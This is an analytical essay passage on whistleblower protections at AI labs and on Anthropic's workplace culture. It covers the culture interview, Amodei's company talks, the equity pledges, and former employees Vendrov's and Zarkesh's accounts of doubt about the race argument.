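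SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so it may give little protection to a salesperson or an ordinary engineer. The European rules also protect former employees, but someone who worked in San Francisco for an American company would probably struggle to use them.

The federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. It would cover former employees and contractors, who would need only a reasonable belief that the danger or violation they report exists. Someone who suffers retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract, including a promise of silence like OpenAI's, could waive these rights. But the bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, which is how Kokotajlo and Leike made their criticisms.

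Grassley and five other senators introduced the bill in May 2025. As of LegisLetter's June 2026 update, it had not moved beyond its first committee referral. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, still listed whistleblower protection among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention". At the end of October, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

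These measures do little to protect someone who says that people at a lab are afraid to raise doubts, because fear is not itself a breach of the AI Act or a specific danger to the public. If fear led a team to skip a required test on a dangerous model, an employee could report the skipped test and mention the fear as its cause. California also limits agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment, but this doesn't cover staff's reverence for their chief executive, which is lawful. Federal labour law lets most non-managers discuss working conditions together, which helps current staff somewhat but is less help to a former researcher giving an interview alone.

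Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. Her former colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right.

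### How the contracts distort the record

Saunders left Leike's team in February 2024. He posted a short note about his work at OpenAI, and when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". In June he signed the Right to Warn letter. Despite his silence in February, he was not content, and the same may be true of many others who left OpenAI quietly between 2019 and May 2024.

Anthropic's use of secret agreements doesn't mean that every former employee who stayed quiet was hiding something bad. After the company released Nanda from his, he wrote that he had nothing "too disparaging to say". His main criticism was that Anthropic might be worsening the race between labs. He was broadly a fan, had recommended its safety jobs to friends and would seriously consider going back. His opinion is weak evidence of what other former employees think, but it shows that satisfied employees can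 sign the same agreements as unhappy ones.

People who speak out under such terms are unusual. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth for a principle. Others have less money at risk because they have sold their shares, never had any or have a secure job elsewhere. Former employees with moderate doubts and financial commitments such as a mortgage are the least likely to speak, so the public hears too little from them. Their accounts might well be the most useful, since people with strong convictions tend to notice different things at work.

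OpenAI's release of its former staff in May 2024 partly tested how much criticism the contracts had held back. Five named former employees signed the June letter, and twelve supported the court brief against OpenAI in April 2025. Hundreds had signed exit papers, so these small numbers may mean that most had no serious complaint. But the release didn't remove every reason for silence. Few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, and confidentiality agreements still applied.

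To help outsiders tell who was free to speak, some people suggested publishing a "canary", a dated statement that the signer has not entered any agreement whose existence they must keep secret. Anyone who later signs such an agreement takes the statement down. Outsiders can then tell whether a secret agreement exists, but not what the person would say without it.

Owning shares can make former employees cautious about criticizing a company even when no contract restricts them. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his vested OpenAI shares, which he could not yet sell and which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was worried about their value, not about retaliation, but someone in his position has an obvious reason not to damage the company's reputation. Anthropic's stock-market listing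 in November 2026 should make its former staff less dependent on the company for permission to sell, once any restrictions on early sales end. They will still lose money if their criticism lowers the share price before they sell.

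## How Anthropic selects and addresses its staff

Anthropic gives every applicant a culture interview, which covers values and motives instead of technical skill. Employees can hear Dario Amodei speak for an hour, about twice a month, on where AI and the company are heading. A company can end up full of believers by hiring people who already believe or by changing the minds of people who don't. Lifton and Lalich worried mainly about the second, so it matters which Anthropic does.

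### The culture interview

In a video that Axios' *Scoop* quoted in August 2026, Daniela Amodei said, "Anthropic's had a culture interview since day one." Former employees told The Washington Post that even back-office and policy recruits went through it. According to the excerpts on Slashdot, an archived 2022 copy of Anthropic's careers page supports their account. Because the page was the company's own, there is little doubt that the interview began early and covered most jobs.

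Anthropic nominates an employee to conduct the interview, in which candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer also asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them, which probably explains the difference.

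Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes five interviews in which candidates may not use AI. The culture interviewer can come from any department and can veto someone who has passed every technical test. The questions get increasingly personal, and the interviewer keeps pressing for the reasons behind past choices. Candidates who worry only about the superficial risks of AI products rarely do well, but those who challenge Anthropic with good arguments gain marks. The article is a secondary account, so its details need some caution. If it is right, a critic of the company could pass the interview, but a skilled engineer who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated probably could not.

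One engineer told The Information that a recruiter had said only a small percentage of applicants get through this interview "unscathed". The remark is vague, and recruiters have a reason to make a job sound exclusive.

The question about shares also has a practical use. A company that might have to stop a profitable project would want to know beforehand whether its staff would accept that, especially after OpenAI's staff revolt in 2023.

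But the question is easy to prepare for. Bloomberg, which Axios cites, found candidates paying thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews with engineers from top AI companies. On Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, one person said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer." This is one anonymous poster's impression, but applicants who read it will learn to hide their interest in money, and the interview will then favour both sincere believers and people who are good at pretending.

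Axios' sources disagree about when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees said it had not previously been part of the process, while posts on Blind indicate that candidates heard it in 2025. Both accounts could be right if the two employees left before 2025, or if only some interviewers asked it. Fore (2026), writing in Fortune the day after Axios published its report, presented it as something Anthropic was "now asking" as its stock-market listing approached. The 2025 posts make it less likely that the listing prompted the question, although Anthropic's shares were already valuable by then.

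### "Are you ready for the cult"

An Anthropic hiring manager once texted a candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The company did not hire the candidate, who may hold a grudge, but The Washington Post reviewed a screenshot of the message. The wording is therefore better documented than almost anything else people have said about Anthropic's culture.

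The message was probably a joke. People say "a bit of" to soften a joke, and a true devotee would be unlikely to call the group a cult when talking to an outsider. The engineers Kunda studied made similar jokes about their employer. But the joke works only if both people can see what in the interview prompted it. The message is therefore decent evidence that one manager thought the interview tested commitment to a creed and could laugh about it. It doesn't show what happens to people after they join. The date of the message would also matter, because Anthropic was a small research company in 2022 and had thousands of employees by 2026.

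### References, pay and the letter to rivals

Recruiters also contact many candidates' former colleagues and friends to ask about the candidates' character, according to the engineer cited by The Information. Employers commonly call former colleagues but less often call friends. An innocent reason could be that a friend's account is harder to coach than a candidate's.

Anthropic does not negotiate job offers, Axios reported. This may put off candidates who like to bargain, but many employers fix pay so that people doing the same job earn the same. The policy is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic selects staff for their beliefs.

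In a blog post of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) also quotes him at a 2024 conference, where he said he tells people to write a document listing their reasons. After the fifth such document, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and sets up a team to do the same thing.

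Amodei says the request is meant to push rivals towards safer practices, and that it has often worked. It may also affect the recruits, because people tend to become more attached to a choice after writing down their reasons and sending them to someone who wanted them to choose differently. This is one of the few practices at Anthropic that could plausibly deepen a newcomer's belief, though writing one letter is mild persuasion and the recruit has already accepted the job.

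### Dario Vision Quests

Staff call Amodei's regular company-wide talks "Dario Vision Quests", or DVQs. A vision quest is a rite in some Native American cultures in which a person goes off alone, usually fasting, to seek spiritual guidance. Amodei said he tried to resist the name at first because it might suggest psychedelic drugs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, summarises Amodei's account of the talks on a February 2026 podcast. He brings a document of three or four pages, speaks for an hour about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, and answers questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video.

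The Information calls the talks monthly, while Quiroz-Gutierrez calls them biweekly and the Post twice-monthly. The schedule may have changed, but about twice a month is the better-supported figure for 2026. The Information also described the talks as having "more than slight religious overtones". It has used "cult" and "religion" in headlines about Anthropic, and the Post's headline called Amodei an "AI prophet". A transcript would be a better guide than these descriptions, because listeners could disagree about whether the same talk on export controls or product plans sounded like a sermon or a quarterly update.

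Between talks, Amodei writes essays and long memos, and answers employees in his own Slack channel. He told the podcast that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. He didn't say what he counts as culture, and an hour-long talk every two weeks would take up very little of that time. The estimate is rough, but it fits investors' accounts that he leaves administration to his sister.

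The Post reported that Amodei's output had established beliefs that people inside the company treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". Its examples were that AI surpassing humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Staff call themselves Ants and can feel they belong to an exceptionally clever group doing the most urgent work. A former employee who left in 2026 described a common attitude there as "We're going to put on our capes", and complained that because colleagues saw themselves as responsible, they also thought it responsible to acquire more power.

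This is one person's account of a general climate, but Amodei has publicly defended a similar idea. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that the company raises the industry's standard by showing that careful AI development is possible. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, he wrote that this works far better if the company is "at the frontier". Staff who accept this have a reason to see each commercial success as good for safety. The argument is coherent and may be right, but it makes it hard for them to say when the company has become too powerful.

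### Hiring believers or making them

Shared beliefs inside Anthropic could come from hiring rather than from the chief executive's talks. Suppose that 40 percent of skilled applicants think AGI could end in catastrophe. If interviewers pass half of these believers and a tenth of the doubters, about 77 percent of recruits will already hold the belief when they join. If a company hired without regard to belief, 40 percent of its recruits would hold it, and the chief executive would have to persuade just over three in five of the doubters to reach 77 percent. A reporter who knew only the proportion of believers couldn't tell whether hiring or persuasion had produced it.

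These figures are invented, but what is known of Anthropic's early staff fits the first company much better. Most of them came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and had worried about AI for years before Amodei began addressing them twice a month. To find out whether later recruits changed their minds, a researcher would have to survey their beliefs in their first week and again a year later.

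Amodei told the podcast in February 2026 that everyone at the company "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". By August, according to a source who spoke to Axios, he questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. This reported worry suggests that neither the interview nor the talks work as well as he would like. If his talks reliably turned newcomers into believers, he would have less reason to care why they joined.

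The report of Amodei's worry may rest on a single person. Axios first published it on 3 August, citing one source familiar with the matter, and cited one source again three weeks later. Other outlets repeated it. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relied on the first Axios report, which contained nothing like the words in that headline. His concern is still easy to believe because the shares had become so valuable.

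### Growth and the listing

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026 and 5,300 when it listed its shares that November. At least 2,800 people, or 53 percent of the staff, therefore joined in between, and more did if anyone left. When the Post described the culture Amodei had spent nearly six years building, most employees had been hearing his talks for about nine months at most.

The listing on 19 November raised $81 billion. According to Fore, an estimated 598 employees other than the founders became worth over $100 million each, but many recent recruits probably have far less. The company warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies describe their own product this way, though lawyers try to list every possible risk in a prospectus.

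Nolan found that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This seems to contradict the Post's description of a tight-knit company whose staff agree on the big questions, but the two reports may describe different parts of the company. Growth would also probably dilute the culture if it depended mainly on hiring people who already shared the founders' fears, because the supply of such people with the right skills was limited.

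Some of the believers outside the company turned against it. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered at its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned that September. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

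The same day, So8res (2026) argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that the company was not acting sensibly by its leaders' own standards. So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. He was unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he thought anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

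Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It blamed competition and a lack of regulation. Critics see the change as a betrayal of the mission. The change also counts against the theory that Anthropic's beliefs are fixed dogma, since its leaders revised a central promise when circumstances changed. Some of the people who cared most about the promise objected openly, and they were evidently more loyal to safety than to Amodei.

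### How many insiders spoke

The main reports about Anthropic's culture draw on a small number of people, nearly all of them anonymous:

| Report | Insiders and applicants | Former employees among them | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, *The Cult of Anthropic* | People who had gone through the interview, including one engineer | None identified | None |
| Axios, August 2026 | One applicant, former employees and other people familiar with the company | Two or three, since the accounts may overlap | None |
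| The Washington Post, excerpted by Slashdot, November 2026 | More than a dozen people familiar with the company's ethos | Part of a group of "several current and former employees" | None in the excerpts |
| Nolan in Fortune, November 2026 | Three former employees and two people familiar with the company | Three | None of the five |

These numbers can't be added together, because the same person may have spoken to more than one outlet. Even the Post's larger group is a tiny fraction of a workforce of 5,300, and it isn't a random sample. Readers also can't tell which teams and years the anonymous sources are describing. A few accounts like these are better evidence about the interview process than about the general mood, because every applicant goes through some version of that process.

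### The company's defence

Anthropic's leaders don't deny that the company is odd. "Some might say weird—and in fact, many have," Daniela Amodei joked at the listing. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remains true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". That statement is generic, but Dario Amodei has offered more specific arguments.

One is candour. He says he tells employees the truth about the company's problems and avoids "corpo speak", the defensive language that he thinks companies often need in public. If so, staff know more than outsiders do, unlike members of a group whose leaders hide things from them. But he also says he can be unfiltered because the company tries to hire people it trusts. His openness therefore depends partly on the screening that critics object to, and the public gets a more guarded account.

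Another is openness to criticism. According to *‘Argue with Dario’*, a summary on the site Allmind, Anthropic's head of growth said the company encourages employees to challenge Amodei publicly in Slack "notebooks", personal channels where staff post their thoughts. He is a senior manager who is proud of the company's growth, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, thousands of colleagues could contradict his account, and it matches what a person close to Amodei told Weinberg and colleagues. A decision that Amodei reversed because staff had objected would be much stronger evidence.

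Amodei does respond to critics outside the company. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine Anthropic actions that he thought were inconsistent with the company's stated principles, including enormous computing deals and a draft bill that would have overridden some state AI laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, in which he thanked Calvin, said something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day", and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. A leader who treated criticism as heresy would be unlikely to write this, but answering a respected outsider in public is easier than tolerating a subordinate who keeps raising the same objection.

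Amodei mainly argued that Anthropic has made costly decisions for safety. His examples included support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos model, and the dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agreed that these decisions had substantial costs, but thought that other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. Axios noted that it is unclear whether such choices lost money overall. After the Pentagon dispute, for instance, Claude became the most popular app in Apple's and Google's American stores.

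Real sacrifices would be good evidence that Anthropic's talk of safety is more than marketing, but weak evidence against the charge that the company is cult-like, because devout groups also give things up for what they believe. Kanter counted sacrifice among the mechanisms that held together the utopian communities she studied.

### The six features at Anthropic

Selection by belief is the clearest of the six. Anthropic has asked applicants about their values since it was founded, and according to Huxiu, a single interviewer can reject a strong engineer over the answers. The best evidence against selection by belief would be that Anthropic hired people who were openly sceptical of AI risk and later promoted them.

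Most of the evidence on Amodei's authority is about how much he speaks. Few chief executives address their whole company for an hour every two weeks, and the Post found a belief at the core of the culture that Anthropic and Amodei "know what's best for the world". But employees can listen to a leader often and still disagree with him about their own work. Accounts of arguments on Slack suggest that Anthropic's staff do, though these accounts come from people with an interest in saying so.

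Anthropic has been more direct than most employers in asking people to give up wealth. Ivan Vendrov recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that around 2022, when he was considering an offer, a recruiter invited him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and said that all the co-founders had made the pledge. Such an invitation becomes a heavy demand only if people who decline it fare worse afterwards. The company has also made much of its staff rich, whereas demanding groups don't usually enrich their members.

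Amodei's candour with staff is evidence that Anthropic does not close them off from information, and employees could hardly avoid the public criticism of the company in the autumn of 2026.

There is little evidence that Anthropic penalizes people for doubting its mission, and most of it is indirect. The Post's former employee asked for anonymity "to avoid retaliation from the company", and Axios' applicant feared losing future job opportunities. Both fears may be sincere, but reporters also grant anonymity for such reasons at companies that aren't described as cults. A named employee who lost work after questioning the mission would be much stronger evidence.

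Leaving Anthropic is expensive mainly because employees forfeit their unvested shares. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, someone who joined in February 2026 would have earned less than a fifth of their shares by the listing. An employee who has lost faith in the mission may well stay until 2030 for the shares alone, and departure counts would hardly distinguish them from a loyal employee.

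## Two accounts of doubt inside Anthropic: Ivan Vendrov and Shaya Zarkesh

In autumn 2026, two former Anthropic employees published accounts, a month apart, of how they lost confidence in their work there. Both used their own names, unlike the insiders in the press reports on Anthropic's culture. Ivan Vendrov joined in late 2022, when the company had about forty people. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and left about three months before he wrote his account. Vendrov describes short scenes and mostly leaves readers to interpret them, while Zarkesh offers a theory of why well-meaning people at Anthropic might misjudge their effect on the world.

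### A small office in 2022

Vendrov was choosing between a job at Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team, working with a friend. He was leaning towards OpenAI. His long-term relationship had just ended, his start-up had left him a little burned out, and the Anthropic job looked stressful. After lunch at Anthropic's office, one of the co-founders took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said the government would do nothing until it was far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that he spoke to them regularly. "They trust me," he added. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment.

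By this account, the prospect of working with someone influential won him over, and political campaigns recruit people in much the same way. He could not check the co-founder's claim over lunch.

At another lunch, after Vendrov had started at Anthropic, someone said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning existential risk, such as human extinction. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

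The teammate had passed the culture interview with a different main motive from the one the first speaker assumed everyone shared, so Anthropic's selection by belief was loose enough to admit such people even when the company was tiny. The pause suggests that the remark broke an unspoken rule, but Vendrov mentions no penalty, and staff at a cancer charity might also go quiet if a colleague said they worked there for fun. The teammate's later career would be better evidence than the pause.

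Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, got a similar impression when he visited Anthropic's office in 2023. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on his blog that July, Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there, and compared himself to a restaurant critic whose hosts talked only about food poisoning. He may have heard more about catastrophe than the staff did from one another, since visitors asked about it. Still, he had no part in Vendrov's story and published his account three years earlier.

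### Doubts he could not argue for

By November 2022 Vendrov was losing motivation. He had expected to help decide how to use the company's AI beneficially, but colleagues had already made most of those decisions. They were pursuing uses such as automated customer support, which would bring in revenue and so help raise money for bigger models and more research. He also doubted that Anthropic's main approach to safety, training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, would still work on far more capable systems. But he writes, "I swallow my doubts." He thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership "very responsive to criticism", and he knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much.

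In December, a friend told him at the opera that he was obviously unhappy. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any argument about it. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence, and then fell very ill over Christmas. When he later told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to fit them in.

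This resembles what Lifton calls "doctrine over person", since Vendrov set aside his own experience in favour of the group's arguments. But nobody seems to have forbidden his doubts or shamed him for them. He lost arguments with his colleagues, and a junior newcomer who loses to specialists can reasonably think he may be wrong. He was also recovering from a break-up and doing a different job from the one he had expected, either of which could make someone miserable at any employer.

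Losing an argument is weak evidence of being wrong when nobody can yet observe the outcome. People who have debated AI risk for years will usually beat someone who has just started, whichever side is right. So a company full of people who argue well could keep a doubter quiet for months without anyone intending it.

His remark about the leadership deserves more weight than similar praise from Anthropic's managers, because he was unhappy there and had no evident reason to flatter anyone. If leaders did respond to criticism, he may have stayed silent more from uncertainty than from fear of them, so his silence alone doesn't show that he was afraid to speak.

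Vendrov also had contact with outsiders. One sleepless night he messaged a stranger on Twitter who was known for eliciting odd behaviour from language models. He had been worrying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving their assistants the character of a "traumatized bureaucrat". The stranger passed him on to a friend, who said he knew and completely distrusted the co-founder who had recruited Vendrov. Vendrov felt unable to end the call, and the man laughed and said he had trained professionally in getting people to talk to him forever. The most manipulative conversation in these scenes was with someone who did not work for Anthropic.

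After the call, Vendrov considered reporting it to the company's security staff but decided against it because he could not recall sharing anything confidential. An FBI agent had recently told employees at an all-staff meeting that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. The warning was reasonable for a company with valuable secrets, but such warnings can make an employee hesitate over an innocent conversation with a critic.

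Vendrov says he is describing one junior person's experience over a short period and has very little idea what happened in the company as a whole. He wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations and changed some personal details. He also says he favours emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers them better and partly because describing them does not break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The second reason creates its own selection effect, because he can safely publish feelings at lunch but not research disputes. Readers therefore learn little about the arguments he kept losing and can't judge whether he should have lost them.

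The few journal lines he quotes are better evidence of his mood than the reconstructed dialogue. After the talk with his manager, he wrote, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like". He sounds more like a tired employee of a demanding firm than a devotee.

### The pledge to give away shares

The recruiter invited Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity. Vendrov found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job depended on his answer, and he agreed to the pledge.

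Large voluntary pledges are normal among effective altruists, many of whom promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged 80 percent of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match the staff's donations. A recruiter who raised such a scheme may have thought it obviously optional. But a candidate who wants the job will find it hard to ask what happens if he says no, and the recruiter could have removed the doubt by saying it was optional. If other candidates had declined and still joined on the same terms, that would be strong evidence against coercion.

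The founders did not want the office to feel like a place to get rich. One evening, years before the stock-market listing made many of the staff rich, the company surprised employees with a sushi chef. A co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would prefer "rice and beans".

A pledge also changes what an employee stands to lose. Suppose someone holds $3 million in shares and has pledged two-thirds. If the company collapses, that person loses $1 million and the charities lose $2 million. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to defend the company but adds an unselfish one, because a higher share price means more money for good causes. Someone who would be ashamed to compromise on safety for personal gain might find it easier to do so for the charities' sake.

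### How Zarkesh reconstructs the race argument

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, thinks something similar happened to the company as a whole. He worked first on training AI to operate computers and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. His letter is about the race argument, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

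1. People who understand the dangers of AGI, and will pay a price to avoid them, founded Anthropic. It is therefore more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead is then an altruistic aim.
3. Inside the company, a decision that might cost it the lead has to clear a very high bar, while a compromise on safety that protects the lead becomes easier to justify.
4. The case for pushing ahead depends on distrusting whoever would lead otherwise. Staff therefore have an incentive to keep a low opinion of competitors, and especially of Altman and OpenAI.
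5. That low opinion gets in the way of agreements to slow down, and without agreements racing continues to look necessary.

Zarkesh accepts the first step as sincere. The news report *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) makes the belief sound more extreme than the letter does. The letter's version requires only that Anthropic be better than its rivals. This weaker belief is easier to hold and still supports the remaining steps.

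His main example is a gradual change of strategy. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as desirable. Zarkesh also cites Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause under certain conditions, which Faisal dates to the February 2026 version of its safety policy. Anthropic also decided to drop "zero data retention", under which it does not keep business customers' exchanges with Claude, and then reversed that decision, which Zarkesh attributes to competitive pressure.

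He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. In his view, it also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the output of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation.

Zarkesh says Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and he is confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". He praises the company's alignment research, its work on regulation and its openness about risk. He also lists sacrifices it made without waiting for rivals, including embedding outside evaluators, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety and delaying the training of its next frontier model.

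That delay is some evidence against his third step, which implies that such decisions face a very high bar. A high bar can still be met, and Anthropic may have delayed because public pressure had become intense by then. But the example shows that the race argument does not settle every decision inside the company.

### How distrust can decide the answer

A little arithmetic shows why opinions of rivals matter so much in this argument. Let *d* be how much racing raises the chance that Anthropic, and not a rival, builds AGI first. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the rival is first, *a* the risk if Anthropic is, and *c* the extra risk that racing creates for everyone by leaving less time for safety work. Racing makes the world safer only if

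*d* × (*r* − *a*) > *c*

The figures below are invented.

| | Harsh view of the rival | Kinder view of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Racing raises Anthropic's chance of being first by (*d*) | 30 points | 30 points |
| Risk if the rival is first (*r*) | 20% | 12% |
| Risk if Anthropic is first (*a*) | 10% | 10% |
| Risk avoided by racing, *d* × (*r* − *a*) | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| Risk added by racing (*c*) | 1 point | 1 point |
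| Net effect of racing | 2 points safer | 0.4 points more dangerous |

In the second column, Anthropic is still the safer company, but its racing does harm. An employee who revises their opinion of OpenAI that far has to conclude that their own work makes catastrophe more likely. Zarkesh says he found a version of this conclusion "deeply unsettling" because he had been proud of the work.

He attributes people's resistance to the conclusion to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence less strictly when it supports what one wants to believe. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people do this only as far as they can build a case that seems reasonable, so skill in argument, which many Anthropic employees have, may help them do it. Zarkesh writes that shared biases are hard to recognise among intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues, and that he did not fully appreciate his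 own motivated reasoning until he left.

### Ordinary rivalry and earned distrust

Employees of most competitive companies think poorly of their rivals, so a low opinion of OpenAI at Anthropic needs no special explanation. Zarkesh adds a reason for staff to resist good news about a competitor. Altruists who work on dangerous technology only because a rival is worse would find it harder than employees of a soap company to keep working with a clear conscience after learning that the rival is decent.

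The mechanism would apply to other labs with a mission. StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?* notes that distrust of Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. If Zarkesh is right, people at OpenAI had the same reason to think badly of Google that Anthropic's staff later had to think badly of OpenAI.

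The founders' distrust of Altman, however, came before Anthropic existed. Ben Mann, one of the founders, said in an interview transcribed in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) that "safety wasn't the top priority" at OpenAI. Amodei said he left over a lack of shared vision and trust, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*. So neither man could have formed that view to justify Anthropic's later acceleration. At most, the incentive to justify it could keep them from changing their minds afterwards.

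They also had some evidence for it. Sutskever and Murati, who were not Anthropic's allies, also accused Altman of dishonesty, and OpenAI did threaten departing employees' shares. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says that Zarkesh agrees Anthropic's distrust has historical grounds. He had been frightened himself because OpenAI seemed careless to him about some of the risks.

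It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's leaders have kept up with what OpenAI does now. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favours both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow down. That supports Zarkesh's claim that rivals have come to share Anthropic's concerns, though Pachocki's opinion does not commit OpenAI to anything.

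Zarkesh puts more weight on OpenAI publishing its models' perplexity losses in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Labs guard these figures closely because they show competitors how fast a lab's basic training is improving. OpenAI published them with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" that could lead to a shared way of pacing progress. He concedes that OpenAI may expect such a measure to give it a competitive advantage, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

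Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier appeared as Zarkesh was finishing the letter. According to Xinzhiyuan, a Chinese AI news outlet, the 4,033-word essay gave OpenAI's disclosure one sentence. Zarkesh found this dismissive, but in the outlet's translation the sentence politely welcomes the publication as a step towards a common yardstick. Amodei may have written so little about it out of contempt, or because he was writing about his own company's plans.

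A memo Amodei wrote to staff during the Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence of his attitude. When it leaked in March 2026, Heath (2026), a technology journalist, thought its most striking feature was Amodei's "clear, abject disdain" for Altman. Employees therefore heard the chief executive's low opinion of their main rival directly from him, which would encourage them to distrust OpenAI whether or not they needed to justify their own work.

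The distrust has not prevented all cooperation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Signing such a letter requires much less trust than sharing secrets, but people who thought their rivals were beyond hope would have had little reason to sign.

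### Hundreds of conversations

Zarkesh says that after leaving he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and that these changed his perspective and strengthened the reservations that had led him to leave. Like the former members of religious groups whom sociologists surveyed, he may have learned to explain his past in the terms of his new acquaintances. Employees of other labs, for instance, have their own reasons to say that Anthropic is unfair to its competitors.

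His beliefs changed at different times, however. By his account, he doubted Anthropic's overall effect before he left, so his new acquaintances can't have created that doubt. His warmer view of Altman seems newer, and he attributes it to conversations after he left. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he now calls his earlier attitude "far too cynical". He may have been correcting an old bias or picking up a new one. A resignation note or message from last summer would show how much of the letter's argument he already believed.

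IT之家 adds that Zarkesh used to call Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. If so, he was also using the phrase before he had his new circle. But employees use such phrases fondly as well as critically, and he says he did not see at the time that the company's distrust might be making enemies of its most important partners.

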